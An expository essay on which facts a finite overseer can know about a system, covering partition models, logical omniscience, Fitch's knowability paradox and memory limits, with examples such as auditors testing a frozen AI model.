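# Knowability: can finite overseers know every fact about a system?

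## What it means for a finite overseer to know a fact about a system

Knowability, a topic in epistemology, concerns which truths can be known. Philosophers and logicians have mostly asked this about knowers in general, including ideal ones with unlimited memory and time. A narrower version of the question is what an overseer can know. An overseer is a person, group or machine that tries to establish facts about a system, such as an auditor checking a company's accounts or a safety team testing an AI model before its release. Real overseers have finite memory and limited computing time. Whether they can know every fact about a system depends on the system and on what "know" and "every fact" mean.

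The claim that an overseer can know every fact may mean that it can know any given fact, or that it can know all the facts at once, which is a much stronger claim. Suppose an overseer has a probe that it can use only once, on any one of a machine's three switches. It can know every setting in the first sense, because it can check whichever switch it chooses, but not in the second, because it cannot know all three settings together.

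### Kinds of fact

The other ambiguity is what counts as a fact about the system. Many facts are particular and concern only the system, such as that line 40 of its code contains a loop or that it outputs 4 when given 17. An overseer can often settle these by inspecting the system or running it once.

A general fact covers the system's behaviour on all inputs, such as that it never outputs a number above 100. One output above 100 would refute this claim, but proving it requires accounting for every input. If there are finitely many inputs, the overseer could in principle try them all, though there may be far too many to try in practice. If there are infinitely many, the overseer needs an argument that covers every case at once, and for some classes of such questions no algorithm always gives the right answer.

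Some facts mention the overseer as well as the system, such as "the system has a fault that the overseer has not found" and "the system's next output will differ from the overseer's prediction." The overseer's own learning or predicting can change whether these are true. Someone who asks about "every fact about the system" may or may not mean to include them, and the answer can depend on that choice.

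### Knowledge, belief and confidence

Knowledge is factive, which means that only truths can be known. If an overseer knows that a program is free of a certain fault, the program is free of it, but an overseer can believe this and be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), philosophers broadly accept that knowledge is factive, and some take belief's lack of factivity to be the defining difference between the two. One of them was Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief* set the pattern for the modern logic of both.

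An overseer can be highly confident in a claim without knowing it. Suppose it accepts 1,000 independent claims about a system, each with a well-founded confidence of 99.9 per cent. On average, one of the claims is false, and the chance that all of them are true is only about 37 per cent. The overseer may be reasonable to accept the false claim, but it does not know that claim, because a claim must be true to be known.

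A lucky guess can be true without being knowledge, and philosophers disagree about what knowledge requires beyond truth. This dispute matters less for negative results, because we can show that an overseer does not know something by showing that one necessary condition for knowledge fails.

### Five principles

Write Kp for "the overseer knows that p", where p is any statement. Most formal arguments about the limits of knowledge use some of these principles:

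- Factivity: if Kp, then p. If the overseer knows that the backup ran, the backup ran.
- Distribution over conjunction: if K(p and q), then Kp and Kq. An overseer that knows that the program stopped and printed 7 knows that it stopped, and also knows that it printed 7.
- Closure under consequence: if Kp and K(if p then q), then Kq. An overseer that knows that the valve is open, and knows that an open valve lets the pressure fall, knows that the pressure is falling.
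- Positive introspection: if Kp, then KKp. An overseer that knows that the door is locked knows that it knows this.
- Negative introspection: if not Kp, then K(not Kp). An overseer that does not know that the log is complete knows that it does not know this.

The five principles are not equally secure. Few people dispute factivity, and distribution over conjunction requires very little of a knower. Closure is plausible for a single short inference, but a knower that drew every such inference would have no mathematics left to discover. Hintikka accepted positive introspection. The philosopher Timothy Williamson rejects it as a general principle, arguing that observations are slightly inexact. Negative introspection is the most controversial of the five, because it requires a knower to be aware of everything it does not know. The computer scientist Aaronson (2011) remarks in *Why Philosophers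 Should Care About Computational Complexity* that it leaves no room for "unknown unknowns". For example, an engineer who has never thought of a certain kind of failure does not know that it is absent, and does not know that she lacks this knowledge.

### The partition model

*Interactive epistemology I* (Aumann, 1999) makes the principles precise with a simple model. It starts with a set of possible states of the world and, for each knower, partitions the set into non-overlapping cells. A knower cannot tell apart the states within a cell. An event is any set of states, and it is true when the actual state belongs to it. The overseer knows an event when every state in the cell containing the actual state belongs to that event, so its information rules out the event being false.

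A system of three bits has eight possible states, from 000 to 111. Suppose the overseer sees only the first two bits, so its partition has four cells of two states each. If the actual state is 101, the overseer sees "10" and cannot tell 100 from 101. It knows that the first bit is 1 and that the first two bits differ. It also knows that if the third bit is 1 then so is the first, because this holds in both states of the cell. It does not know that the third bit is 1 or that the number of 1s is even, though both are true.

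The eight states have 2⁸ = 256 subsets, and each subset is an event. Half of these events, 128, contain 101 and are therefore true. The overseer knows a true event only if the event also contains 100, so it knows 64 of the 128. The count is the same whichever state is actual.

Every true event contains the actual state. If the overseer's cell contains k states, the overseer knows a true event only if it also contains the other k − 1. Each of these requirements halves the number of qualifying events, so the overseer knows 1 in every 2^(k−1) true events.

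| Bits the overseer sees | States in its cell (k) | True events it knows, out of 128 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 128 | all |
| 2 | 2 | 64 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 1 in 8 |
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 in 128 |

An overseer that sees all three bits has only one state in its cell and knows every true event. In this model, then, a finite overseer can know every fact about a finite system. An overseer that sees none of the bits knows only the event that contains all eight states, which is always true.

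These shares are easy to misread because they give every event equal weight. If an overseer sees 990 of a system's 1,000 bits, it knows 99 per cent of the bits. But its cell contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, so it knows only 1 in 2¹⁰²³ of the true events. Most events are long, arbitrary lists of states that nobody would ask about.

An overseer may need to know far less than everything. Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, use a related model for a human operator who supervises an automated machine. They assume that the operator cannot know all the machine's possible behaviours, because there are too many. They require that whatever the operator thinks she knows is true, and that she always knows when the machine is in an unacceptable state. In terms of partitions, no cell may contain both acceptable and unacceptable states. If the only dangerous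 states of the three-bit system are 110 and 111, the overseer that sees two bits always recognises danger, although it misses half the true events. The same overseer would never recognise danger if the dangerous states were those with a 1 in the third bit. Moses and Shamo give the example of an aircraft with a single "wheels up" indicator. When the indicator is off, the pilot cannot tell whether the wheels are locked down or still moving, and so cannot tell whether the aircraft is ready to land.

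The choice of states also matters. Moses and Shamo describe a driver with a warning light for low brake fluid. If the light is perfectly reliable and stays off, the driver knows that the fluid is above the critical level. If we add a state in which the light has failed and the fluid is critically low, she no longer knows this, even when the light works and there is plenty of fluid, because her information does not exclude the failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this standard as one on which the knower's information rules out every possibility of error. Almost nobody knows anything about a real machine by that standard. One response is to admit only the states allowed by a stated assumption, such as "the light works", in which case the claim to know is only as well supported as the assumption.

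The model can also represent facts about the overseer. With the partition fixed, "the overseer does not know that the third bit is 1" is true in all eight states, so the overseer knows it. Negative introspection and the other four principles hold in every partition model. If the overseer may or may not have looked at the third bit, a full description of the situation needs 16 states, and the number of events rises from 256 to 65,536, even though the system itself has not changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when two or more knowers may be uncertain about one another, no fixed finite number of states can represent everything they might know about each other's knowledge.

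### Missing information and missing computation

The partition model leaves out the work of reasoning. A theorem of arithmetic holds in every state, so it corresponds to the event that contains all of them, and every overseer knows that event, even one that sees no bits. An overseer that knows an event also knows every event that follows from it. Logicians call this idealisation logical omniscience, and Halpern and Pucella explain in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that the standard models of knowledge share it.

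No person or machine is like this. Aaronson observes that he can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a forced win. In a smaller example he takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, many people can quickly work out whether 43 × 37 = 1591 but would probably struggle to find the prime factors of 1591. The two answers have the same content, so the partition model cannot distinguish them.

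The gap can be enormous for an overseer of software. If the overseer has the complete code of a program whose output depends only on its input, then in the partition model it knows the output for every input, because the code determines them all. In practice, finding one of those outputs might take a century of computing.

An overseer can therefore be ignorant of a fact because it lacks information, as with the hidden third bit. No amount of thought will help then, and it needs more access to the system. It can also be ignorant because it has not done the computation, even though it could in principle work out the fact from the information it already has. In that case it needs more time, a better method, or someone else's answer that it can check.

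### Explicit and implicit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is what an overseer can state or use, and implicit knowledge is everything that follows from it. Anyone who knows arithmetic implicitly knows the factors of 1591, and this knowledge becomes explicit once they work the factors out or look them up. The partition model describes implicit knowledge. An overseer that does not know a fact in the model therefore cannot know it explicitly from the same information, but an overseer that does know it in the model may still be unable to produce the answer.

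Halpern and Pucella compare four ways of modelling knowers that are not omniscient. A modeller can list the statements the knower knows, require the knower to be aware of a statement before it can know it, or admit "impossible worlds", in which logical truths may fail. In the fourth method, which suits a machine overseer best, the knower runs an algorithm that answers "yes", "no" or "?" to each statement, and it knows the statements that get a "yes". To be sound in Halpern and Pucella's sense, the algorithm must answer "yes" only to statements that the knower also knows in the standard sense.

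Halpern and Pucella recall a theorem that all four methods can represent any finite set of statements as what a knower knows, provided that the model may leave the knower with no logically consistent world that it considers possible. No principle of knowledge then holds automatically. Even distribution over conjunction can fail, since the set may include "p and q" but omit p. Anyone who reasons about explicit knowledge therefore has to add the principles back separately. Factivity returns by definition. Distribution over conjunction is a modest addition, because an overseer that can state "p and q" can almost certainly state p, but full closure under consequence would bring back omniscience. In the set-theoretic model of *Unawareness of Theorems*, an agent that is unaware of a theorem can also be wrong about what other agents know, which matters wherever one overseer relies on another.

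### Finite and bounded knowers

A finite knower has finite memory, so it has only finitely many possible states of knowledge. A bounded knower is a finite knower whose computing time is also limited. People, institutions and computers are all bounded, but the finite knower is a useful abstraction because it shows what limited memory rules out even with unlimited computing time.

Moses and Shamo strictly limit how their human operator reasons. She reads the display, draws some automatic conclusions, such as which of two numbers is larger, and then applies a fixed list of inferences once, without reasoning further from the results. (They reserve the term "explicit knowledge" for the information on the display, which is narrower than what the operator can state or use.) What she "knows" by this process need not be true. If a faulty light misleads her, then on a factive account she has a false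 belief.

The line is harder to draw for bounded knowers in general. Aaronson points out that there is no sharp boundary between what people know at once and what they could know after some thought. Many readers will have learned that 91 is composite but need a moment to recall it. Probably none has ever considered 83,190, yet they can see immediately that it is composite. He suggests that knowing often means having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. That would explain how someone can know the product 43 × 37 but not the factors of 1591, because they have a fast method for multiplying and none for factoring.

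A single question belongs to many families of questions, some harder than others. Whether 432,150 is composite is a hard question for a person who treats it as an arbitrary large number, and a trivial one for a person who notices the final zero. Aaronson does not claim to have solved the problem of logical omniscience, and doubts that a fully satisfying account exists. Whether an overseer can know a fact within its limits may depend on whether it has spotted the feature that makes the question easy.

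### Ways of being unknowable

A truth is knowable for a given knower if it is possible for that knower to know it. The definition is restricted to truths because, as Heylen (2018) points out in *Factive knowability and the problem of possible omniscience*, some falsehoods would count as knowable if "knowable" just meant "possibly known". For example, if it is not raining but could have been, then "it is raining" is false but possibly known, because someone who looked out of the window while it was raining would have known it.

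"The overseer cannot know this" can still mean several things, which run here from the weakest to the strongest:

- Unknowable at this cost: the overseer could find the answer, but not with the time, memory or money that it has. The factors of a very large number are like this for someone with a pencil.
- Unknowable at this time: the overseer cannot find the answer now at any price. If a coin toss tomorrow will set one of the system's bits, nobody may be able to know its value today, and anyone with access can read it the day after.
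- Unknowable to this knower: the overseer can never know it, though another might. The third bit is like this for an overseer with no access to it, now or later.
- Unknowable to anyone: no possible knower could know it, whatever its senses, memory or speed.

Each claim implies the weaker ones. If nobody could ever know a truth, then this overseer cannot know it today with its present resources. The reverse does not hold, so showing that a fact takes many resources to learn, or is hidden from one particular observer, does not show that it is unknowable in principle. Examples of such facts are easy to find, but it is much less obvious that any truth is unknowable to everyone, since one can always imagine a knower with better instruments and more time.

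## True facts that would be false if known: the Church–Fitch argument

Suppose a memory cell held a 1 at midnight, and nobody read it before the machine was destroyed. If nobody ever finds out what the cell held, then the statement "the cell held a 1, and nobody ever knows that it did" is true. But nobody could know this statement, because anyone who knew it would know that the cell held a 1, which would make its second half false. Better instruments would not help, because using them to find out what the cell held would also make the statement false.

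True statements of the form "p, and p is not known" are called Church–Fitch conjunctions, after the logicians Alonzo Church and Frederic Fitch. The fact p may be ordinary. Anyone who had looked at the cell at midnight could have known that it held a 1. But nobody can know the whole conjunction, that the cell held a 1 and nobody knows it did.

### From a referee report to a paradox

In early 1945 Church refereed a paper by Fitch called "A Definition of Value" for the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. *Fitch, Church and Nagel Papers* (2006), the philosopher Joe Salerno's catalogue of the archives, traces what happened. Church's handwritten first report, from January or February, contained the earliest proof. Fitch replied, and Church answered with a second, more formal report. In April Fitch withdrew the paper because of a defect in his definition of value. He published the proof in a different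 paper in 1963 and credited an anonymous referee. Researchers identified the referee as Church only in 2005.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), Fitch wanted to define value by informed desire, not to attack a theory of truth. Roughly, a thing is valuable to a person if there is a truth such that she would desire the thing if she knew that truth. If nobody can know the truth in question, the condition that she knows it can never be met and the definition becomes trivial, so Fitch limited it to knowable truths. His Theorem 5 states that if there is a truth nobody knows, there is a truth nobody can know.

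W. D. Hart and Colin McGinn rediscovered the result in 1976 and used it to argue against verificationism, the view that all truths are verifiable. The result had been easy to overlook. Timothy Williamson recalls in *Tennant's troubles* that when he was a student at Oxford, between 1973 and 1980, Michael Dummett's arguments made anti-realism a constant topic of discussion. Although the anti-realists held that all truths are knowable, Fitch's argument did not come up.

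### The proof

Read Kp as "someone at some time knows that p". The first six lines show that nobody can know a Church–Fitch conjunction.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K(p and not Kp) | Assumption, to be refuted |
| 2 | Kp and K(not Kp) | Line 1, by distribution over conjunction |
| 3 | Kp and not Kp | Line 2, by factivity applied to the second half |
| 4 | Not K(p and not Kp) | Line 1 led to a contradiction, so it is false |
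| 5 | Necessarily, not K(p and not Kp) | Line 4, because whatever logic proves is necessary |
| 6 | It is not possible that K(p and not Kp) | Line 5, because what is necessarily false is not possible |

Now add the knowability principle, which states that if p is true, then it is possible that Kp, whatever p may be.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | If (p and not Kp), then it is possible that K(p and not Kp) | The knowability principle, applied to the conjunction |
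| 8 | Not (p and not Kp) | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | If p, then Kp | Line 8, by classical logic |

Since p could be any statement, if every truth is knowable, then every truth is known. Hardly anyone accepts this, apart from theists who believe that God knows everything. Most people will therefore conclude that some truths are unknowable.

The proof also works if K means "this auditor knows on Monday" or "some member of the committee knows" instead of "someone at some time knows". *Unknowable Truths* (Goodsell, Hawthorne and Yli-Vakkuri, 2024) states the result for any property of propositions that is necessarily factive, necessarily distributes over conjunction, and does not belong to every truth.

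Philosophers disagree about how surprising this is. Williamson thinks it is an embarrassment for certain theories of truth but does not conflict with common sense. Others, including Jonathan Kvanvig, find it strange regardless of those theories, because "every truth could be known" seems much weaker than "every truth is known", yet the second follows from the first in a few lines of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on whether or where the proof goes wrong.

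### Can someone know a conjunction without knowing its halves?

Church did not accept his own proof. He pointed out that no law of psychology forces people to believe the consequences of what they believe. Someone who failed to draw the most obvious consequences would be a fool, but "it is an empirical fact that there are fools", and a great enough fool might believe a conjunction without believing either half. A sensible person might do so too, because distraction or sudden death can interrupt any inference, as Williamson observes.

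Jago (2010), in *Closure on Knowability*, replies that the proof survives on a weaker premise. He imagines Fred, who has just proved "p and q" without noticing that it is a conjunction. Fred may not know p, but he could easily add two steps to his proof and know both halves. So Jago assumes only that if someone knows a conjunction, it is possible to know both halves together. Because knowledge is factive, nobody can know both p and "nobody ever knows p", so nobody knows their conjunction.

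Goodsell and colleagues weaken this reply by objecting that a fool might know a conjunction when one half would become false if she tried to draw the inference. A Church–Fitch conjunction is such a case. If the fool comes to know p, the other half, that nobody ever knows p, becomes false. Fred's two easy steps are therefore unavailable in the one case where the proof needs them.

Williamson has a better version, which uses factivity but not distribution. Suppose p is true but is not part of any conjunction that anyone ever knows. Then the statement "p, and p is not part of any conjunction that anyone ever knows" is true. If someone knew this statement, then by factivity p would not be part of any known conjunction. But the statement would itself be a known conjunction with p as a part, which is a contradiction. So nobody can know it, whatever their reasoning ability.

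Goodsell and colleagues accept this reasoning but question whether there is any such p. Their argument uses the sentence "everything that is actually true is true", which they call α. A logician can prove α, and so presumably knows it. Yet α is false in every possible circumstance that differs from the actual one, because something that is actually true would be false there. Some philosophers think that two statements true in exactly the same possible circumstances are the same proposition. If they are right, α is the same proposition as "α and p" for every truth p, and anyone who knows α knows a conjunction containing p.

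This objection has little force against an overseer's explicit knowledge, meaning the statements the overseer can produce and use. An overseer that stores α does not store every truth about the world. A finite list of finite statements leaves out most truths altogether, so Williamson's version applies to it.

### Levels of knowledge, and belief in place of knowledge

Church also saw a way out through the theory of types, which sorts statements into levels to keep them from referring to themselves. According to *Church's Solution to the Knowability Paradox* (2006), also by Salerno, Church allowed the theory to block the use of factivity that the proof requires. In a modern version, level-one knowledge is knowledge of statements that do not mention knowledge, and level-two knowledge can also be about level-one knowledge. Someone might then know at level two that p is true and that nobody knows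 p at level one. Line 3 becomes "someone knows p at level two, and nobody knows p at level one", which is not a contradiction.

But it is hard to see how anyone could know p at one level and not at the other. Jago argues that anyone who knows p also knows that p is true, and vice versa. If so, whoever knows at level two that p is true also knows p at level one, and Jago shows how to rebuild the contradiction from there.

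Few people reject factivity, and giving it up would not clearly help, because there are related arguments about rational belief. Someone who rationally believed "p, and nobody ever rationally believes p" would presumably have to rationally believe p while also believing that nobody does. This is not yet a contradiction, since beliefs can be false, so the argument needs a further premise, such as that no one can rationally hold both beliefs together.

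### The intuitionist escape

Line 9 depends on classical logic. Intuitionists, who tie the truth of a statement to the possibility of establishing it, do not accept that refuting "not q" is enough to establish q. From line 8 they can derive only "if p, then it is not the case that nobody ever knows p". Williamson suggested in 1982 that the proof might give anti-realists a reason to adopt intuitionistic logic rather than abandon anti-realism.

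However, the intuitionist must still accept line 8, and so must deny that there are any unknown truths. Williamson suggests expressing our ignorance as "not every truth is known" instead. In classical logic this implies that some truth is unknown, but in intuitionistic logic it does not, so the intuitionist can consistently accept it while denying that there are unknown truths.

Philip Percival raised a further objection to the intuitionist, based on undecided statements. Even in intuitionistic logic, line 8 implies that if nobody ever knows a statement, it is false. In the case of the melted machine, nobody ever knows that the cell held a 1, so it did not hold a 1. But nobody ever knows that it did not hold a 1, so that is false too. To avoid this contradiction, an intuitionist who accepts the knowability principle has to deny that any statement remains undecided for ever. The intuitionist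 can again say "not every statement is decided" without granting that there is an undecided one. But the underlying principle is very hard to believe for ordinary facts about the world, because everyone's failure to look at a memory cell does not seem to settle what was in it.

Goodsell and colleagues give an argument that doesn't need distribution or, for most of its length, classical logic. It uses a true proposition, α, that could be true only if everything were just as it actually is. For any number x, the statement "either α is true, or nobody ever knows anything and the mass of the sun is exactly x kilograms" is true, because α is true. If someone could know this statement, there is a possible circumstance in which someone does. In that circumstance somebody knows something, so the second alternative is false and α must be true. The circumstance is therefore no different from the actual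 one, and someone actually knows the statement. So if all truths are knowable, people know a statement of this kind for every value of x, including all the values that nobody will ever think about.

An intuitionist cannot take the last step, and can conclude only that none of these statements is unknown. Dummett was willing to accept such claims because he read "not" as "we could never in principle be in a position to assert". Goodsell and colleagues answer that the same reading would also make it acceptable to claim that there is no rock that nobody ever thinks of. No one can produce a counterexample without thinking of the rock, but there are plainly many such rocks underground. Their reply seems right insofar as the intuitionist wants to talk about rocks and memory cells as well as mathematics.

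### Knowing the fact from another situation

Dorothy Edgington proposed in 1985 to change the knowability principle instead of the logic. On her version, if p is actually true, then it is possible to know that p is actually true, where the knower may be in a different possible situation from ours. Suppose a technician could have looked at the memory cell. In that possible situation, she might know that in ours the cell held a 1 and nobody ever knew it. This is not a contradiction, because her situation is not the one in which nobody knew the cell's value.

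Williamson doubts that the technician could have such a thought. When she thinks "actually", she refers to her own situation. Nothing that happens in ours affects her, so it is unclear how she could pick out our situation from the endless others in which nobody looked. Edgington has since answered that the possible knower may share the relevant history with us. The technician's past could match ours until she looked, which might give her some understanding of what would have happened if she hadn't.

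Even if that works, Edgington's new principle has an odd consequence. Heylen examined formal models of her proposal and found that they avoid the conclusion that every truth is known. But if the principle holds throughout such a model, there is a possible state in which the knower knows all the actual truths at once, not just a different state for each truth. Heylen thinks this is unacceptable. The same step, from being able to know any given fact to being able to know all of them together, failed for the overseer with a single-use probe.

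In a related suggestion, Kvanvig argued that "Nobody ever knows p" is about different people in different possible situations, so it was a mistake to insert the conjunction into the knowability principle at line 7. Williamson replied that a sentence can depend on the context in which someone utters it and still keep the same meaning when we use it to talk about other possibilities. For example, when I say "I might not have been tired", I am still talking about myself.

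### Restricting the principle

Neil Tennant gives up the claim that every truth is knowable but keeps as much of it as he can. He calls a statement Cartesian if supposing that someone knows it does not lead to a provable contradiction, and he claims only that every Cartesian truth is knowable. Lines 1 to 3 show that Church–Fitch conjunctions are not Cartesian, so this restricted principle does not apply to them.

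Critics complained that the only reason for the restriction was to avoid the paradox. Tennant answered that restricting a claim to exclude degenerate cases is normal practice, and that the restricted claim still poses the interesting question. The truths that the proof shows to be unknowable are unknowable because of their logical form. Realists usually mean instead that parts of reality might be beyond our reach because of what they are like, and the proof has no bearing on that.

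Williamson then tried to show that the restricted principle fails too. Let p be "there is a fragment of Roman pottery at that spot", and suppose that p is true and that nobody ever knows it. Let n be the number of books actually on his desk, and consider:

- p, and if anyone ever knows p, then n is even.

The conjunction is true, because p is true and nobody ever knows p. If it is Cartesian, someone could know it. Anyone who did would know p and would also be right about the second half, so n would be even. It is therefore possible that n is even. But n is a particular number, such as 13 or 14, and a number that could be even is even, so n is even. The same argument with "odd" in place of "even" shows that n is also odd.

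Tennant replied that the two conjunctions cannot both be Cartesian. If there are 13 books, knowing the first conjunction would imply that 13 is even, which contradicts arithmetic. If there are 14, knowing the second would imply that 14 is odd. He extended this argument in *Williamson's Woes* (2010), arguing that the label n leads to a contradiction with arithmetic once one applies the theorem that every natural number is provably odd or provably even. In *A Critique of Cartesian Knowability*, Nunley defends Williamson's objection and argues that Tennant's later definition of "Cartesian" does not escape it.

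The dispute depends on what a proof of inconsistency may use. If it may use the fact that n is 13, Tennant is right. If it may use only what someone who has not counted the books can learn from the name "n", both conjunctions pass the test and Williamson is right. The drawback of Tennant's reading is that nobody can tell which of the two statements his principle covers without counting the books.

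Berit Brogaard and Salerno found another route to the paradox that avoids the forbidden conjunction. It assumes positive introspection and the converse of the knowability principle, that whatever someone could know is true. Suppose that p is true and nobody knows it. Then someone could know p, and by positive introspection someone could know that someone knows p. By the converse principle, someone does know p. Positive introspection is disputed, and the converse principle is false if "could know" means only "knows in some possible situation", because some propositions that are actually false are known in other possible situations.

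### Unknown for one, unknowable for one

The arguments so far have treated all knowers together. *Unknown Truths and Unknowable Truths* (Fan, 2023) develops a logic with separate agents, in which a truth is knowable for an agent if some truthful public announcement would leave the agent knowing it. An announcement deletes every state in which the announced statement is false. Fan's example is the true statement "it is raining, but Ann does not know it". Ann cannot know this, whatever anybody announces, but Bob can, for instance if he is standing outside and knows that she is asleep in a windowless room.

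If someone announces the statement to Ann, it is true when they announce it but becomes false once she takes it in. Fan proves more generally that whenever p is an unknown truth for an agent, the statement that p is an unknown truth for that agent is an unknowable truth for them. But p itself may still be knowable. When p is a plain fact such as "it is raining", announcing p is enough to make it known.

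Another of his results resembles the single-use probe. In a model with three states, an agent knows neither p nor q. She can come to know that she does not know p if someone announces q, or that she does not know q if someone announces p, but no announcement lets her know both facts.

Fan also proves that every logical validity, meaning every statement that holds in all his models, is knowable. Any truth that is unknowable in his sense is therefore contingent. But the agents in his models are logically omniscient, so they know every validity before anyone announces anything. The result therefore does not show that a bounded overseer could find the proof of a difficult theorem.

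### A machine that cannot say what it has not seen

Most of these arguments combine knowledge with possibility, but Alexander's *A purely epistemological version of Fitch's Paradox* leaves possibility out. It replaces the knowability principle with the assumption that if p is true, the knower does not know that it does not know p. From this it derives that if p is true, the knower knows that it knows p.

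The derivation uses distribution over conjunction and the rule that the machine knows whatever can be proved, but not factivity. Suppose the machine knows "p, and I do not know that I know p". By distribution, it knows p, and it also knows that it does not know that it knows p. Since "I know p" is then true, Alexander's assumption rules out the second piece of knowledge. So the machine never knows the conjunction. We have proved this, so the machine knows that it does not know the conjunction. If the conjunction were true, the assumption would rule out this knowledge too. The conjunction is therefore false, so if p is true, the machine knows that it knows p.

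The assumption is absurd for people, since someone who has not opened a letter knows that they do not know what is in it. Alexander finds it "somewhat plausible" for a machine that learns facts such as "the fifth user-input is a 0" and reasons about them in a very simple language. The machine cannot express how many inputs it has received, and if it requests one that has not arrived, it freezes until the user supplies it. It also cannot predict later inputs from earlier ones. It could conclude "I do not know that the fifth input is 0" only by observing that the fifth input is 1. So if the fifth input is 0, the machine never knows that it does not know this.

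The conclusion is less alarming for such a machine than for a person, since a machine that eventually receives every input it can describe might well come to know every truth it can express. But few useful overseers are like this. An overseer that records which tests it has run can see that a test is missing and know that it does not know the result.

### One overseer, two overseers, all overseers

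Suppose a company freezes a version of an AI model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Let p be "the model answers yes to this prompt", and suppose p is true. Overseer A has not tried the prompt and does not know p. Then "p, and A does not know p" is true, but A cannot know it.

Overseer B can know both halves of the conjunction by running the prompt and checking A's records. The proof then fails at line 3, which now reads "B knows p, and A does not know p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case in which someone watching a card game knows that John has the best hand and that none of the players knows it. But if B tells A the answer, the conjunction becomes false and B can no longer know it.

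A can also wait. If A does not know p on Monday but runs the prompt on Tuesday, then on Tuesday A can know "p, and on Monday A did not know p", which it could not know on Monday. An auditor can likewise discover an error that she missed last year. Waiting does not help with "p, and A never knows p", because A cannot know that statement at any time.

Even on Monday, if A knows that it has not tried the prompt and has no other evidence, it can know that either the model answers yes and A does not know it, or the model does not answer yes and A does not know that. A cannot know which. For many purposes this is what an overseer needs to know, because the overseer can then see which test is missing.

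Adding overseers only helps when they are outside the group that the statement mentions. B can know what A misses, and a third overseer can know what both of them miss. Let K mean "some overseer at some time knows", and suppose that the company deletes the model before any overseer tries the prompt. If no overseer ever learns p in any other way, then "p, and no overseer ever knows p" is true, but no overseer can ever know it. Adding B does not help because B is an overseer, and waiting does not help because the statement covers all times. Someone who is not an overseer, such as a customer who tried the prompt, might still know it.

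The philosophical replies are still available here, but they help the overseers very little. Denying distribution would at most allow a fool to know the conjunction, and Williamson's version produces a similar statement that even the fool cannot know. Edgington's principle places the knowledge in a possible situation where an overseer ran the prompt, which doesn't help overseers if none of them actually ran it. Tennant agrees that the conjunction is unknowable and excludes it from his principle. The intuitionist refuses to say that there is an unknown truth about the model, but cannot tell the overseers what the model would have answered. This refusal is also harder to maintain for one overseer at one time. Intuitionists accept classical reasoning about questions we have a method of settling, and we can often settle whether A knows p on Monday by looking at A's records.

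All these cases start from a fact that the overseers do not learn, but the proof does not show that they could not have learned it. The contradiction in line 3 arises only because the second half of the conjunction says that nobody knows the first. A could have found out the first half, "the model answers yes to this prompt", by running the prompt. The argument therefore shows that if the overseers never learn some fact about the model, there is an unknowable fact about the overseers and the model together, but it does not show that there is an unknowable fact about the model alone. If the overseers did at some time learn each fact about the model, no Church–Fitch conjunction about it would be true.

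## Finite memory and the number of facts about a system

Whether overseers could learn each fact about a model depends partly on how many facts there are and how much the overseers can store. If there are infinitely many truths about a system, a knower with finite memory cannot store them all:

1. A memory of B bits has at most 2^B possible contents, so the knower has at most 2^B states of knowledge.
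2. In each of these states, the knower holds finitely many statements.
3. There are infinitely many truths about the system.
4. So there are truths that the knower does not hold in any of its states.

The conclusion covers the knower's whole life, provided that the same memory contents always stand for the same statements. A finite number of finite lists contain only finitely many statements in total, so having more time does not remove the limit. Keeping notes on paper does not remove it either, because the notes count as memory.

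The third premise is easy to satisfy. If a program accepts any whole number as input, there is a truth about what it does with each one. There are infinitely many truths even about a single switch, if we count trivial ones like "there are fewer than 2 switches here", "there are fewer than 3", and so on. The second premise is more doubtful, since a knower might store a rule and work out the instances when it needs them.

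Even if all the premises are true, they show only that some truths are unknowable to this knower. Any truth that someone can write down could fit in some larger memory.

### More states than memories

Memory can also run out when the system is finite. Suppose a system has N bits, all 2^N settings are possible, and the overseer has B bits of memory, where B is less than N. The memory has at most 2^B possible contents, so by the pigeonhole principle at least two settings must leave the overseer with the same memory, and it cannot tell them apart by memory alone. In the partition model, at least one cell must contain 2^(N−B) or more states.

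The overseer may be able to choose what to record. With two bits of memory, it could store the first two bits of a three-bit system, which gives four cells of two states each. It could instead store the number of 1s, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The states 000 and 111 are then each alone in a cell, so in either of them the overseer knows every fact about the system. The other two cells contain three states each, and in those states it knows only one in four of the true events. So a memory too small to identify every state may still identify the actual one.

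The memory needed to record a system's state depends on how many states are possible, which may be far fewer than the system's size suggests. If a system's 1,000 bits are all copies of one switch, one bit of memory is enough to record them.

The limit also applies only to what the overseer holds at one time. An overseer with one bit of memory can check any bit of the system, then overwrite the result with the next bit it checks. If a million bits arrive one after another, it can find out whether the number of 1s is odd or even by flipping its own bit each time a 1 arrives.

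An overseer that is part of the system it oversees, as monitoring software is part of the computer it monitors, cannot store a bit-by-bit record of the whole system. If the overseer's memory has B bits and the rest of the system has R bits, where R is at least 1, the record needs B + R bits, which is more than the overseer has. Adding memory does not help, because the new memory is also part of the system.

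The overseer could leave its own memory out of the record, since it can read that memory directly. If it has room to copy the other R bits, and the copy is always accurate, only one state of the whole system is compatible with its memory. But if a bit outside can flip after the overseer has copied it, two states are compatible with the same memory, and the overseer does not know which is actual, however much memory it has. Its claim to know the whole system depends on the assumption that the copy is accurate, much as the driver's knowledge of her brake fluid depended on the warning light.

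### A model's weights and its answers

A finite record can settle more facts than anyone could list. For example, a language model might have a trillion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they take up 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes, which fit on an ordinary hard drive. If the model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens. Nobody could list the model's answers to all of them, because the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms to write them on.

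Suppose the decoding is fixed and deterministic, meaning that the software always turns the model's calculations into text by the same rule, without random choices. The weights and the software then determine the answer to every prompt. An overseer that stores both implicitly knows all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ answers, and can make any one of them explicit by running the model on its prompt, if it has time for the computation.

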